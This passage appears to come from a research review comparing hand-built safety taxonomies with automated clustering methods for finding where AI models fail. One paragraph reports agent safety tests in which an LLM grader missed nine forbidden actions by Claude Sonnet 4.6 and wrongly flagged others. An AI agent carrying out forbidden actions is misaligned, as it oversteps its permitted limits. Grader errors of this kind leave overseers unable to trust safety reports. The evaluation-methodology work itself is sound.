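| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU maths (5) | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
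| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health (2) | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting, the simplest method, often scored near 4, where descriptions are generally detailed enough to be useful. At 3, they often leave out something important. IntegrAI's highest score was 3.25, on Claude 3 Opus, when it was also given the model's written reasoning. Adding the reasoning gave mixed results overall. When it lowered scores, the descriptions tended to mention a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of the concept it tested.

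Mapper Graphs had both the highest and lowest scores in the table. The highest, 4.53, is less impressive than it looks because all five maths subjects in MMLU counted as weaknesses for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A method could therefore score well just by naming the subjects, without finding where the model failed more often.

The measure also favours methods that return many descriptions, because wrong ones carry no penalty. The team could score only weaknesses that already had a label, so a method would have earned no credit for finding a real weakness that cut across the curriculum standards. The results therefore show how well these methods reproduce hand-made categories, which a taxonomy already provides. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably write better descriptions.

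Stringham and colleagues also tested whether such descriptions help people. In an earlier study, teaching people the weaknesses that IntegrAI had found in GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no gain in their accuracy when they answered MMLU questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues used the same descriptions but asked people only to predict when they should avoid relying on the model. Of 20 participants, 18 improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009).

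Everyone saw the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, so some of the gain could come from practice. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. People improved mostly on subjects that the descriptions mentioned by name, and did worse where they applied a description to questions it didn't clearly fit. People may find a familiar label, like those in most taxonomies, easier to use than an accurate but unfamiliar one.

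### Grouping questions by which models fail them

*FailureScope* compares discovered groups with existing labels more directly. It uses 2,664 questions from six capability benchmarks and the results of 18 models. It clusters the questions by which models passed them, and gives much less weight to their wording. A science question and a maths problem can therefore be in the same group if the same models fail both. The method formed 25 clusters from the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed.

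The test was to find a new model's weakest clusters with as few questions as possible. The program set aside one of 18 models as the new model, built the clusters from the other 17, and asked the new model a small sample of questions. It then ranked the clusters by how badly the model seemed to do and compared this ranking with the one from all the questions, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of cluster pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.81 means that about 90% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties.

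| Questions asked | Sampled by discovered cluster | Sampled by source benchmark | Sampled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 250 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

With 50 questions, the discovered clusters did better than the benchmark labels (0.81 against 0.64), but the 95% intervals overlap. By 100 questions, the clusters no longer had an advantage.

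The target also favours the discovered clusters, because the task is to recover a ranking of those same clusters. Sampling by cluster guarantees some questions from each one, while sampling by benchmark may miss a small cluster entirely. Sampling by benchmark might well have done better if the task had been to rank the six benchmarks by difficulty. The existing labels were also very coarse, and a fairer comparison would have divided MMLU into its dozens of subjects.

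The same method found groups that a list of subjects would miss. On 363 long-conversation tasks, the largest cluster had 162 tasks that all five models failed. Most of these were at the longest conversation length tested, although the clustering did not take length into account. Another cluster had 21 tasks that only GPT-5.4 failed, probably because of a fault in the test software.

A third set of results comes from safety tests of AI agents. In one group of tests, an LLM grader reported that the agents had carried out a forbidden action in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, but records from the computer they were using showed that none of them had. In another group, the grader reported no violations in 30 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the records showed nine. These gaps are strong evidence that the grader makes mistakes. They offer little support for the clustering, because it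 had only nine combinations of test and model to sort, and a person could have spotted the problem by reading through them.

The study's only author, Nicholas Saban, works for Patronus AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, and so has a commercial interest in methods like this one.

### Novelty and coverage

Discovery methods are better at finding weaknesses nobody expected. In the benchmark review by Yu and colleagues, 170 of 210 safety benchmarks used fixed prompts to test only risks their designers already understood, and two were built to find entirely unforeseen risks. Clio, by contrast, found that safety classifiers were mistaking game statistics for violence, although nobody had set it up to look for that error.

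Automated slice discovery depends on failure labels, so it mostly finds new places where a known kind of failure occurs, rather than new kinds of failure.

Hand-built taxonomies do better than slice discovery on harms that haven't happened yet. A sample of real conversations may contain no requests about biological weapons, and if the model has never failed on one, slice discovery has no failures to group. A taxonomy can cover the category anyway. The AILuminate benchmark, for example, includes 1,000 secret prompts on indiscriminate weapons.

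People can also identify a risk by thinking about how a system works. For example, when an agent's history gets too long, the agent has to summarise it, and the summary may leave out a safety instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks with a table of risks and points out that none of them tests for this one. Clustering the benchmarks' prompts wouldn't have revealed the gap, because none of the prompts covered this risk.

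A taxonomy can still give a false impression of completeness. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks in the review state which risks they cover, so readers have to guess which risks a good score on any of the other 138 leaves out.

### Cost, repeatability and accountability

A taxonomy takes a lot of work to build and comparatively little to reuse. Building AILuminate took eight teams of volunteers and three paid suppliers, but the next developer only needs to run 12,000 prompts. In slice discovery, a program does the grouping, and most of the work is in confirming the results. By the earlier calculation, telling a 6% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 710 prompts in each of two groups per slice, or 28,400 for 20 slices. This is more than all the prompts in AILuminate, and the developer has to repeat the tests for each new batch of slices.

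Building *FailureScope*'s clusters also requires running every question on many models. Over half of the pass-or-fail entries in its main table were missing, and the program filled them with averages.

Fixed prompts are easier to repeat than a search. A second run of *FailureScope* on the same data produced 23 clusters instead of 25. That is a small change for someone exploring, but a regulator couldn't easily track "cluster 14" from one year to the next. Taxonomy results can also drift, for example when the graders change or a company changes the model behind its service. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that item response theory can detect such a model change.

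Taxonomies have their clearest advantage in accountability. People can read AILuminate's definitions and object to them, and a law or contract can refer to a named category. MLCommons reports that two standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and that it is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on what makes a good benchmark. A discovered slice has no such standing, and a developer who finds an embarrassing one can leave it out of the report without anyone knowing.

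AILuminate's definitions are published, but its process is not fully open. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate had no public comment period and follows US cultural norms. MLCommons also keeps the details of its graders secret to stop developers from using them to get perfect scores, so outsiders can't fully check the labels.

### Turning confirmed slices into categories

The two approaches work well in sequence. *HarmProfile* (2026) already sets them side by side, with a hand-built list of 57 kinds of harm and a separate set of topics for its high-risk clusters. A developer could go further and let the taxonomy grow:

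1. Run the existing taxonomy, and label each response by the harm it contains. AILuminate assumes that a violation belongs to the same hazard as the prompt, but a prompt about defamation can produce a response that helps with a crime.
2. Search for slices within each category, and in real conversations that fit no category.
3. Test the most serious candidates on fresh prompts, with people checking the labels.
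4. Decide what each confirmed slice is. Children's doses could become a subcategory of health advice. A weakness in Chinese affects many harms, so it would work better as a property to vary in every category.
5. Write a definition with examples of acceptable and unacceptable responses. For the dosage category, a disclaimer should not excuse a wrong dose.
6. Write new prompts, keep some of them secret, and publish the change as a new version.

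The fourth step needs a person, because a high failure rate doesn't show that a group deserves its own category. Bennion and colleagues note that the annotators of Aegis 2.0 could suggest additions by describing in their own words any risk that the list didn't include.

Adding categories also makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose a model fails on 2% of 12,000 prompts, and the developer adds 1,000 dosage prompts on which it fails 16% of the time. Its overall failure rate rises to about 3.1%, although the model hasn't changed. Publishing the old score next to the new one for at least one version avoids this confusion. The developer should also keep severe categories in which no model currently fails, since a later model might.

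### The missing comparison on safety and honesty

No published study appears to have run both approaches on the same model with the same budget and compared the safety or honesty failures they found. The Stringham and *FailureScope* comparisons concern school problems, exam questions and code. AutoBencher caused more safety failures than HarmBench, but it took its harmful topics from human taxonomies, so the comparison was partly between two taxonomies. The three traits that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found concern safety and truthfulness, but they describe how models differ from one another, not where a particular model fails.

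A fair comparison would need a set of failures found without either approach. Experts could read a large sample of real conversations and mark, say, 500 lies and unsafe answers. One team would test the model with an existing taxonomy and another would search for slices, using the same number of model responses and hours of human work. Each team would submit 20 descriptions of weak areas. It would be scored on the share of the 500 failures that fit its descriptions and penalized for the share of acceptable responses that also fit, so neither team could win by describing nearly everything.
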